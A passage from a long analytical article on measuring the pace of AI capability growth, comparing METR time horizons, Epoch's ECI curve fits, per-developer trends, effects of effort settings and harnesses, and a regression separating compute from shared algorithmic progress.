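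METR's change of tasks explains only part of the gap. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. A 55% increase would raise the single sigmoid's ceiling to about 5.4 hours and the two-technique version's to about 13 hours.

METR's checks also suggest that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon could be lower than estimated. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve reduce the estimate by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks reduces it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public AI research tasks. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans might justify lowering it by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

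Claude Opus 4.6 still exceeds the single sigmoid's ceiling under any one of METR's central corrections, but this result does not rule out the two-technique version. Claude Mythos Preview is stronger evidence against that version, but it is at the edge of what METR can measure.

Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. The failure of their ceilings does not undermine the point about fragility, because curves with a ceiling of three and a half hours, a ceiling of nine hours or no ceiling could all be fitted to the same 15 models. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, makes a stronger claim in its title. In the abstract, they argue that the data do not support exponential growth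 even over short periods. That is hard to maintain after horizons rose faster than METR's original exponential.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* proposes using Lindy's law to estimate how long a trend will last when we don't know what drives it. Under this law, a trend will probably continue for about as long as it already has. In the simplest version, a trend that has lasted a years ends within the next s years with probability s / (a + s). For a trend that began in 2019, the chance of an end within two years is 2/9, or 22%. If the relevant trend began with the reasoning models of September 2024, it is about two years old and the chance is 50%. The estimate therefore depends on whether progress since 2024 continues the old trend or started a new one.

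### METR's change of doubling time

METR's reported doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. Both figures in the first row use the old estimates for models before GPT-4.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons that double every 196 days grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, while those that double every 89 days grow by a factor of 17. The 196-day figure averages slow early growth with fast recent growth, because the longer measurement periods include the shorter ones.

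Part of the difference between the two columns comes from the new tasks, which lowered the horizons of GPT-4 versions and raised those of recent models, steepening any line between them. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. But the speed-up also appears on the old tasks, where the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109.

The exact recent rate is less certain than the speed-up. For models from 2023 onwards, the confidence interval for the doubling time is 129 to 211 days on the old tasks and 107 to 161 days on the new ones. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a LessWrong post, argues that METR's measurements show the trend over several years but are too noisy to show it over shorter periods.

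METR's chart therefore bends upwards on a logarithmic scale, whereas the theorem's product bends downwards. The formula with a separate reasoning factor can produce an upward bend, because a new technique adds growth when it arrives, but so can a continuously accelerating trend.

Another LessWrong post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compared four possible shapes for the growth of ability over time by fitting each to METR's results on the new tasks with a Bayesian version of item response theory. All four fitted about equally well but led to very different forecasts.

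| Growth of ability | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The power law could have bent either way, and it bent upwards when fitted to the data. The post therefore finds more support for acceleration than for a slowdown, although the curve that levels off fits almost as well. Its main comparison removes one result at a time and predicts it from all the others, including those of later models. This tests how well a curve fills gaps in the data, which is much easier than forecasting. Adding the older models produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well.

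### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI first looked for such a kink in the ECI by fitting two connected straight lines to 17 record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Two lines also scored better than one in 80 to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the criterion penalised the extra parameters.

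Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests forecasts instead. It uses four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, built from several benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch built the two extra indexes with item response theory, as it had done for the ECI, but from results on individual questions.

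For each measure, the study compared eight curves. The first was a single straight line. The second had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, so it allowed both a jump and a change of slope. The third could break once, at any date, if the data justified it. The other five accelerated continuously: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. An exponential in the logarithm of the time horizon is a double exponential in the time horizon itself.

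Epoch tested the curves with expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, measured the curve's errors on later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first cutoff was in June 2024. Epoch decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff. A curve that merely bends to fit the latest points has no advantage in this test, though it could score very well on in-sample error, the measure that Ge and colleagues reported.

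Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of models can affect the result:

- **Record models** is the selection in Epoch's usual charts.
- **Named releases** includes the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
- **Daily maximum** records the best score available on each day.
- **Daily interpolated** draws straight lines between successive records and reads off a value for each day.

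A list of releases gives more weight to periods with many releases, while the daily versions count each day once. Interpolation also removes the lag between releases, so a faster release schedule alone does not look like faster progress. Epoch's main conclusions held for all four versions, so more frequent releases cannot be the main cause of the measured acceleration. Three versions pool the records of all developers, and the fourth pools the main models of three companies, so none shows whether each company sped up.

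Progress accelerated on three of the four measures. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But on each individual measure, several continuously accelerating curves did almost as well.

Epoch judged close results by repeatedly dropping one observation, or a block containing a tenth of the daily data. It counted a curve among the best if the curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. The study is therefore stronger evidence that progress sped up than of how it sped up. This matters for forecasts because separate lines imply one change followed by steady progress, whereas a hyperbola implies ever faster progress.

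The separate lines also benefit from hindsight. Nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models in June 2024, because none existed until September. The test shows that the two lines extrapolate well once there are enough models of both kinds, but not that anyone could have predicted the break.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. It also notes that only about a year of WeirdML data precedes the reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change in the trend.

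The three measures that accelerated all focus on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in fields where answers are harder to check.

### Two groups of models or one faster trend

Epoch AI's later ECI slopes are 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. They are based on 13 reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning models, each the best of its group at release. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points.

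On one reading, the break is a composition effect. Each of the two groups advances along its own straight line, and the frontier accelerates because the record passes from the slower group to the faster one. If the groups had had the same slope, the jump would have raised the frontier once without changing its later slope.

But the reasoning models' slope is steeper, and that added more to the gain than the jump did. On these lines, the frontier rose about 29 points from September 2024 to June 2026, from 132.6 to 162. The old slope would have provided 11 of those points, the jump added almost 5, and the steeper slope added the remaining 13 or 14.

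The break can also be read as a real acceleration, because the same developers adopted a better method. All 23 models on the two lines come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so new companies entering the field did not cause it. The best models from these companies improved faster, even though the break is a composition effect when each type of model is followed separately.

Neither interpretation shows that reasoning caused the change, because the two groups also come from different periods. Epoch counted every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven it named. It counted every later model as reasoning. The two lines therefore overlap for less than six months, and any other change in AI development around that time would also appear as a difference between the groups.

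Progress among non-reasoning models seems to have sped up about six months before the first reasoning model. Their best score rose by only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11.1 points in the year between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5. The slope of 6 averages these two years. However, GPT-4's score is uncertain, and a version from June 2023 scored only 122. If Epoch's estimate for the original version is too high, progress was steadier than it appears here.

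The estimate of a break in April 2024 is weaker evidence for an earlier cause, because its method required the two lines to meet and so could not represent a sudden jump. Epoch's reasoning line, extended backwards, crosses the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. If there was a jump in September and a steeper slope after it, a fit that forces the lines to meet would therefore place the break months too early.

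People on LessWrong have suggested several other explanations. One is that developers began using reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers before their models wrote out long chains of reasoning. Some people suspected this because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at software engineering for a non-reasoning model. Another is that developers used cleaner training data with more examples of programming.

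Training on human ratings of answers is a less likely cause, because OpenAI was already using it in 2022. AI coding tools also seem an unlikely cause, since the acceleration began well before they were much use to researchers. Epoch notes that more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate.

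The acceleration may also be real but temporary, because reinforcement learning started from a very small share of training compute. Suppose reinforcement learning compute grows 50-fold a year while total compute grows fivefold. Its share then rises from 1% to 10% in one year and to 100% in the next, after which reinforcement learning compute can grow no faster than the total. If reinforcement learning's contribution to progress depends on how fast its compute grows, progress will slow at that point, even if the technique still works as well as before.

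A temporary acceleration could still have a lasting effect. If horizons double every three and a half months for two years and then return to doubling every seven, they end up about 11 times as long as they would have been without the speed-up. This two-year lead remains after the growth rate returns to normal.

The ECI showed no such slowdown by September 2026. The reasoning line, fitted to record models up to June, predicted a score of 165.3 for early September, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra, the next record model, scored 167.

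## Following one developer or one model over time

Epoch's comparison of growth curves pooled models from several companies, so it could not show whether each company kept pace with the frontier. A trend fitted to one developer's releases can show this, and two scores per company are enough for a rough version. On 29 February 2024, OpenAI's best model was GPT-4, at 126.2 ECI points, and Anthropic's was the new Claude 3 Opus, at 126.5. In early September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Both companies gained about 16 points a year, as did the frontier.

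A rate calculated from only two scores is uncertain, though. The 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so an error in that score could change OpenAI's rate by up to two points a year. A line fitted through many releases is more reliable if the releases are comparable.

### Building a comparable series

A fair series follows models of the same product tier. OpenAI sells some of its models in a Pro version that uses more computation per answer. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, GPT-5 Pro is 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 Pro is 3.0 points ahead of GPT-5.5. A series that switches from standard models to Pro versions counts this growing gap as progress. Anthropic added a tier above its Opus models in June 2026. Its first model, Claude Fable 5, scored 4.8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which had come out 12 days earlier.

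The choice of tier affects METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed after October 2025. Anthropic gained 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. It then gained 18.0 points a year up to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, 1.4 times the earlier rate. If the series ends with Claude Fable 5 instead, the later rate is 22.4 points a year, or 1.7 times the earlier rate.

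The series should also include every release in the tier, because a line through only the models that set a company record leaves out the weaker ones. GPT-4.5, for example, scored 5.0 points less than o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. A line through OpenAI's record-setting models, including Pro versions, rises by 16.3 points a year, and their scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A line through all its standard full-size models rises by 15.7 points a year, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Using only the record-setting models therefore barely changes OpenAI's slope but makes its progress look much steadier.

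All the scores must also come from one edition of the index. In an Epoch AI table that ends in December 2025, GPT-5.2 was 1.8 points ahead of GPT-5.1. In the September 2026 table it was 3.7 points ahead, although neither model had changed. Claude Fable 5.1 had 166 points in October, but Lee gives it 164 in the Bayesian edition. Combining the 164 with the older score for Claude 3 Opus would lower Anthropic's rate from 15.8 points a year to 15.0. Early models can shift even more. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, puts GPT-4 at 122, four points below its score in the September table.

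### Six developers on the ECI

The table applies these rules to Epoch's September 2026 data, which end on 13 August. Each series starts on or after 29 February 2024 and contains the largest standard model from every launch. It leaves out small models, such as the mini, Flash and Haiku versions, and the premium Pro and Fable models. The joint frontier consists of the models in the six series that beat all earlier ones. "Scatter" is the standard deviation of the scores around the fitted line, and the last column gives the longest time a developer took to beat its own best score.

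| Series | Models | Points per year | 90% interval | Scatter | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 | 15.7 | 13.6 to 17.8 | 3.3 | 126 days |
| Anthropic | 14 | 13.9 | 12.9 to 14.8 | 1.5 | 125 days |
| Google | 8 | 16.5 | 13.8 to 19.2 | 2.1 | 223 days |
| Meta | 8 | 14.9 | 12.8 to 17.0 | 2.6 | 367 days |
| xAI | 7 | 13.1 | 9.0 to 17.2 | 3.2 | 223 days |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 12.5 | 10.5 to 14.6 | 2.2 | 233 days |
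| Joint frontier | 16 | 14.8 | 13.9 to 15.7 | 1.6 | 113 days |

The joint frontier's slope of 14.8 is between OpenAI's and Anthropic's and only slightly above the six-company average of 14.4. If the strong version of the pooling argument were right, the frontier would have risen considerably faster than the individual developers. Google and Meta improved at least as fast as the frontier, although Meta never held the record. DeepSeek and xAI were slower on these estimates, but xAI's estimate has a very wide interval, and its first model in the table dates from December 2024.

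The intervals account only for the scatter of the scores and treat each release as independent. The true uncertainty is larger because a company's successive models share methods and Epoch estimates all the scores together.

Anthropic's figure also shows that composition effects can occur within a company. Its Sonnet and Opus lines each gained 14.5 points a year, but the combined series gained only 13.9. The Sonnet models were Anthropic's best in 2024 but the weaker of the two lines in 2026, so they lowered the end of the combined series.

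The Bayesian edition allows a rough check, because Epoch still fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By Lee's scores, Anthropic gained 34 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.1, or 15.5 a year. OpenAI gained 16 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or 14.9 a year, and the frontier gained 16.3 a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra. These rates are about as high as those in the table, though they are not strictly comparable because they cover different periods and end with premium models.

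The weak reading, that pooling companies' scores makes the frontier smooth, has more support, but mainly from companies other than the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta once went a year without beating its own best score, and Google, xAI and DeepSeek each went more than seven months, while the joint frontier never went more than 113 days without a new record. But OpenAI and Anthropic never went more than 126 days without beating their own best scores, so pooling shortened their longest waits by less than two weeks. Anthropic's scores also lie as close to a straight line as the frontier's, even though they include weaker releases and the frontier includes only record scores.

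### Gains between successive releases

The same series look much less regular when viewed one release at a time. The table lists the change in ECI from each model to the next.

| Developer | Successive changes in ECI points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2, 0.3, 6.7, −6.4, 13.3, −5.0, −0.1, 9.5, 2.9, −0.4, 3.7, 2.9, 0.3, 2.2, 2.4 |
| Anthropic | 3.5, 4.3, 7.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.5, 3.0, 5.0, −2.8, 3.8, 1.8, −1.9, 5.7 |
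| Google | 5.5, 2.9, 9.0, −1.6, 2.8, 7.2, 1.6 |
| Meta | 6.4, −3.3, 1.8, 5.6, 19.5, 1.8, 0.8 |
| xAI | 8.3, 7.8, 5.2, −2.9, 4.7, 2.3 |
| DeepSeek | 8.5, 6.6, −2.6, 4.9, 3.0, 1.5, 2.8, 5.9 |

Ten of the 56 changes are negative, but few of these mean that a company's technology got worse. OpenAI's results swung widely because, between September 2024 and April 2025, it alternated between two parallel product lines, reasoning models such as o1 and non-reasoning models such as GPT-4.5. Its 9.5-point gain was between two models released two days apart. After GPT-5, its changes ranged only from −0.4 to 3.7 points.

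Changes of that size are hard to distinguish from measurement error. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 is about five points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.5. If two models' errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.2, so a gain must exceed 3.6 points to be clearly above zero. Only one of OpenAI's five gains after GPT-5 is that large. The threshold may be somewhat lower because errors partly cancel when two models are scored on the same benchmarks.

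Some of the remaining irregularity comes from uneven gaps between releases. Meta's gain of 19.5 points from Llama 4 Maverick to Muse Spark is the largest in the table, but it took a year, so the pace was only moderately faster than Meta's average.

Neither a developer's past trend nor the frontier trend reliably predicts how its next model will score. The Llama models improved by about 9 points a year, which would put Meta at 141 in April 2026, when it released Muse Spark. Epoch's trend for record-setting reasoning models would put it at nearly 160. Muse Spark scored 152.6, 11 points above the first forecast and 7 below the second. Meta had set up a new research laboratory between the Llama models and Muse Spark, so they arguably come from two different developers.

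Both methods worked for Google. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes that model as Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in more than seven months. The best Flash model released in that time scored only 2.5 points higher on the ECI than Google's previous Pro model. Yet Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, close to the 166.3 that the line through Google's eight earlier Pro models gives for the day it was announced. Epoch's frontier trend gives almost the same value. The agreement was partly luck, since the 90% interval for the forecast from Google's own models runs from 160 to 172. Neither line could have predicted the seven-month gap.

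### What the developer trends leave open

Looking at one developer at a time removes the effect of pooling companies but not the effect of growing resources. Each company's computing power grew quickly over the same period, so the slopes do not show how fast a company with a constant budget would improve.

The six slopes are also not independent, because developers learn from each other. Four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, DeepSeek released its own, R1, which gained 6.6 points over a model less than a month older. That gain counts toward DeepSeek's slope, but it probably owed a good deal to OpenAI's demonstration that the approach worked. If OpenAI had been the only developer, it would have had fewer published ideas to draw on, and its slope might have been less steep.

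Finally, this selection of companies has survivorship bias. Epoch's table lists models from Stability AI, Databricks and MosaicML in 2023 but none later, so they have no trend to include. Mistral AI stayed in business but improved more slowly, from 121.0 points with Mistral Large in February 2024 to 142.5 with Mistral Medium 3.5 in April 2026, or about 10 points a year. Part of the gap may come from the change from the Large to the Medium product tier. Leaving out such companies overstates how fast the typical developer improved, but not how fast the frontier advanced, because none of them held the record during this period.

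Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. This would affect the slope of a developer's trend only if the resulting advantage changed over time. A constant three-point advantage would raise DeepSeek's whole line without making it steeper, while an advantage that grew by one point a year would add one point a year to its slope.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark gains exaggerate a developer's progress on real work. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete inside the company at 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This evidence is useful because it comes from one developer's own work. But four months is short, and staff may give better systems harder tasks, which would hide some of the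 improvement.

### One developer's time horizons and the date of o3

METR's time horizons allow a similar check on OpenAI. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, o3 had 91 minutes in April 2025, GPT-5 had 138 that August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 162 in November. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon doubled about every 200 days. METR's pooled estimate of the doubling time on the same tasks, for models from 2023 onwards, is 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211. OpenAI's progress may have been slightly slower than the pooled rate, but its doubling time falls within that interval.

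The doubling time varies far more over shorter stretches of the same series. For OpenAI's horizon, the implied doubling time was 188 days between o3 and GPT-5, but 450 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The second figure comes from a 17% gain over 104 days, which is well within the noise of METR's measurements.

The timing of a release can distort a short trend just as much. OpenAI announced its first o1 models in September 2024 and o3 98 days later, but it did not release o3 to the public until April 2025. METR estimated o1's horizon at about 40 minutes and o3's at about an hour and a half, 2.25 times as long. The doubling time is 84 days if o3 is dated by its announcement and 185 days if it is dated by its public release.

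METR uses public release dates, which avoids mixing them with announcement dates. The 84-day figure is also hypothetical, because the version of o3 that OpenAI showed in December may have differed from the one METR tested. Still, the example shows how a company's decision about when to release a model can look like a change in its rate of progress. A longer series reduces the effect. From GPT-4 to o3, the doubling time is 159 days using o3's announcement date and 188 days using its release date.

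### One model with several scores

The simplest reason the same model's score changes is a different inference budget, the amount of computation the model uses while answering. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, and Artificial Analysis reports a score on its Intelligence Index for each.

| Effort setting | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Low | 43 |
| Medium | 52 |
| High | 55 |
| Extra high | 55 |
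| Maximum | 57 |

Moving from low to medium effort adds 9 points, and the three higher settings together add only 5 more. The total gain from low to maximum effort, 14 points, is more than half of the 23 points by which Gemini 4 Argon outscored Google's previous Pro model on the same firm's index.

The same setting can also yield different scores in different editions of an index. At the end of September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 53 points at maximum effort instead of 57, most likely because the firm had revised its index.

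Even the ranking of companies can depend on the effort setting. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index at its maximum setting but ties with its rivals at 62 points one setting lower. The names of the settings don't correspond to equal budgets either. At "high", its highest setting, Gemini 4 Argon wrote an average of 62,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task, while GPT-6 Astra reached the same score with 27,000 at its maximum setting.

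Tools and software can matter more than effort. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which a model must work out the rules for itself. A harness, or scaffold, is the software that connects the model to the puzzles and manages what the model remembers between moves. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize, which runs the test, treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure.

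The higher score shows what GPT-6 Astra can do with software built for it, which is how many customers will use it. But only the lower score belongs on a chart with other companies' models tested on the standard harness. Plotting the higher score there would credit the model with an improvement that came from the harness.

Evaluators must also decide how to score refusals. Claude Fable 5 refuses some questions, and Anthropic's system can pass these to Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered itself, and at or near the top when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the others. Its standing dropped significantly when evaluators counted refusals as failures. The right rule depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Customers care about whether a question gets an answer, but a researcher following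 one model should not credit it with another model's answers.

Time horizons are especially sensitive to scoring rules. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on the rule, and METR did not consider them robust. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest. The two higher figures exceed the length of METR's longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours, so they come from extrapolating the fitted curve.

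### When settings change between models

A setting that adds the same amount to every model's score raises the level of a trend but leaves its slope alone. The slope changes when evaluators give the new setting only to later models. Suppose an evaluator tests an old model under setting A and its successor under setting B. The measured gain is

new(B) − old(A) = [new(B) − old(B)] + [old(B) − old(A)].

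The first bracket is the improvement with the setting held fixed. The second is a fixed-model change, which would have occurred without a new model. To separate them, the evaluator has to rerun the old model under setting B or run both models under A. The result can depend on which setting the evaluator chooses, because some models benefit more than others from extra computation or a better harness.

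A new setting that raises scores distorts the slope more in a short series than in a long one. If ten models are released at equal intervals over two and a half years, and a new setting adds three points to the scores of the last five, a straight line fitted to all ten rises 1.6 points a year too fast. If the ten were released within one year, the error would be 4.1 points a year. The error shrinks as more models are released with the new setting, because the three-point gain happens only once.

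Premium models have had a similar effect on the ECI frontier. The joint frontier of standard models rises by 14.8 points a year. Including the Pro versions and Claude Fable 5 raises the slope to 15.8, so more expensive tiers account for about one point of the yearly gain. The effect is larger in OpenAI's recent series, which gained 12 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. If the series ends eight weeks later with GPT-6 Astra, a higher-tier model, the rate is 16.

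The scoring rule can determine whether progress in time horizons appears to have slowed down or sped up. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes on METR's newer tasks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol 11 months later, with a horizon of 11.3, 71 or 270 hours depending on the scoring rule. These figures imply that OpenAI's horizons doubled every 202, 78 or 54 days, respectively, over that period. The slowest rate is close to METR's long-run trend since 2019, and the fastest is nearly four times as fast.

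## Separating compute, shared progress, developer and model by regression

A developer's trend reflects both growing compute and better methods, some of which may have come from its rivals. Researchers use regression to try to separate these influences by comparing many models at once. Suppose two models came from the same developer. If they came out in the same period but one used ten times as much compute, the difference between their scores is evidence about compute. If they used equal compute but came out a year apart, it is evidence about methods.

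Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied this idea to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. (Mertens also led the survey of text-based work described earlier.)

### The equation and the compute multiple

The regression has the form

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε,

where

- y is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, after a correction for guessing, so the left side is the log-odds of the score
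- β₀ is a constant
- C is training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens of training text
- δ is the period effect, which is the same for all models released in one of three periods and measures shared algorithmic progress
- ν is the developer effect, with a separate value for each of ten major developers and for groups of smaller ones
- ε is the residual, the part of a model's score that compute, period and developer do not explain.

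The fitted slope β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. This raises a score of 50% to 69%, or a score of 80% to 90%.

Any other effect can be converted into a compute multiple M, the factor by which compute would have to grow to raise the score equally. Setting β · log₁₀ M equal to δ gives

M = 10^(δ/β).

The effect of the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692 relative to the first, October 2022 to September 2023. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5. A developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from the last. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, which implies that this multiple grew about 3.5-fold a year.

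Shared progress was not steady at that yearly rate. The effect of the second period is 0.702, slightly larger than that of the third, so the regression shows no shared progress between them.

### Differences between developers and between models

The baseline for the developer effects is the group of small developers. The table converts each effect into a compute multiple in the same way.

| Developer | Effect in log-odds | Standard error | Compute multiple |
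|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60 |
| 01-AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Qwen | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

Nvidia got 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and about 27 times as much as DeepSeek. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to rank these companies. The 95% interval for OpenAI's multiple runs from 0.2 to about 550, so OpenAI may have been no more efficient than a small developer.

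High multiples also do not necessarily mean better algorithms. Epoch AI mentions Microsoft's Phi models as an example of the gains from synthetic data, which larger models generate to train smaller ones. The calculation counts the compute used to train the small model but not the compute used to train and run the larger one.

Differences between one developer's models are about as large as those between developers. After the regression accounted for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of the residuals among the ten major developers used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. The gap is 1.27 in log-odds, about the difference between scores of 35% and 65%. Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as causes. Errors in the compute figures would also appear in the residuals.

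### Why compute matters more at the frontier

The regression explains 53% of the variation in log-odds. Compute, period and developer overlap, so the share each explains depends on the order in which they enter the regression. Mertens and colleagues average over all possible orders, a method called a Shapley decomposition. Compute accounts for 32% of the variation, developers for 14% and shared progress for about 7%. The other 47% remains in the residual.

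Yet they attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The figures differ because they measure different things. The 32% concerns differences in score among all 809 models, many of which are fine-tuned versions of the same base models. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 models derive from only 211 base models. The calculation assigns each version its base model's compute, so compute cannot explain differences between versions of the same base model.

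The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, used about 10^23.9 operations and scored 30.2%. The best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used an estimated 10^27.6 operations, about 5,000 times as many, and scored 84.6%. The table breaks down the gain in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and does the same for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%.

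| Part | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute alone contributes more than the whole gain at the frontier, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its compute, developer and period, while Llama 2 70B did better. The developer row is most directly relevant to pooling, because it measures a composition effect, the record passing from Meta to OpenAI. That change accounts for only 0.3 of the 2.5 on these estimates, but the standard error on OpenAI's effect is 0.69, so the true contribution could be zero or several times as large.

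The range of 80 to 90% is less meaningful than this table. It rests on compute's share of each model's score, which is 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. That share depends on how much compute is treated as zero, and a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. Excluding the model's own residual, compute accounts for 80% of GPT-4.5's total if counting starts at 10^20 operations and 71% if it starts at 10^23. The change from one model to another does not depend on the starting point.

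### How well the regression identifies the parts

Companies rarely publish the compute used for closed models. For 16 models, the dataset uses estimated parameter and token counts from the website LifeArchitect.ai. GPT-4.5 appears to be one of these. Its figure of 10^27.6 FLOP is about eight times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which came out later and had the largest known training run. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute at the frontier grew about 630-fold rather than 5,000-fold. At the same slope, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.2, and much of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency disappears.

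Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these models, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. They report that compute is still the largest contributor, at 1.5 log-odds. Its share of the total gain is unclear, however, because the published figures for that total are inconsistent. The two models' scores imply 1.8, the table gives 2.5, and the listed parts add up to 1.2.

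The estimate of compute's share of the frontier gain depends even more on the slope than on the compute figures. The slope is 0.789 in the full sample, but among major developers it is 1.096 for models with less than the median compute and only 0.467 for those with more. With the slope for large models, the 5,000-fold growth in compute contributes 1.7 log-odds, about two-thirds of the frontier gain. Also using the lower compute figure for GPT-4.5 reduces the share to about half, although correcting that figure would also steepen the fitted slope somewhat.

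Estimates of shared progress depend on the sample just as strongly. The multiple is 7.5 for all models, about 2 for the major developers and about 51 for their large models alone. The last figure is high partly because the formula divides by the slope, which is shallow for large models.

The regression also uses one constant effect for each developer, so it cannot show whether one company improved faster than another. If a developer's methods improved relative to everyone else's, the improvement appears in the residuals of its later models. Mertens and colleagues had too few models per company to let the developer effects vary over time.

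They let the compute slope change between periods. The estimate rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the increase of 0.16 has a standard error of 0.19, so it is compatible with either no change or a large one. A rising slope would mean that newer methods help more at larger scale, so no single multiple would describe shared progress.

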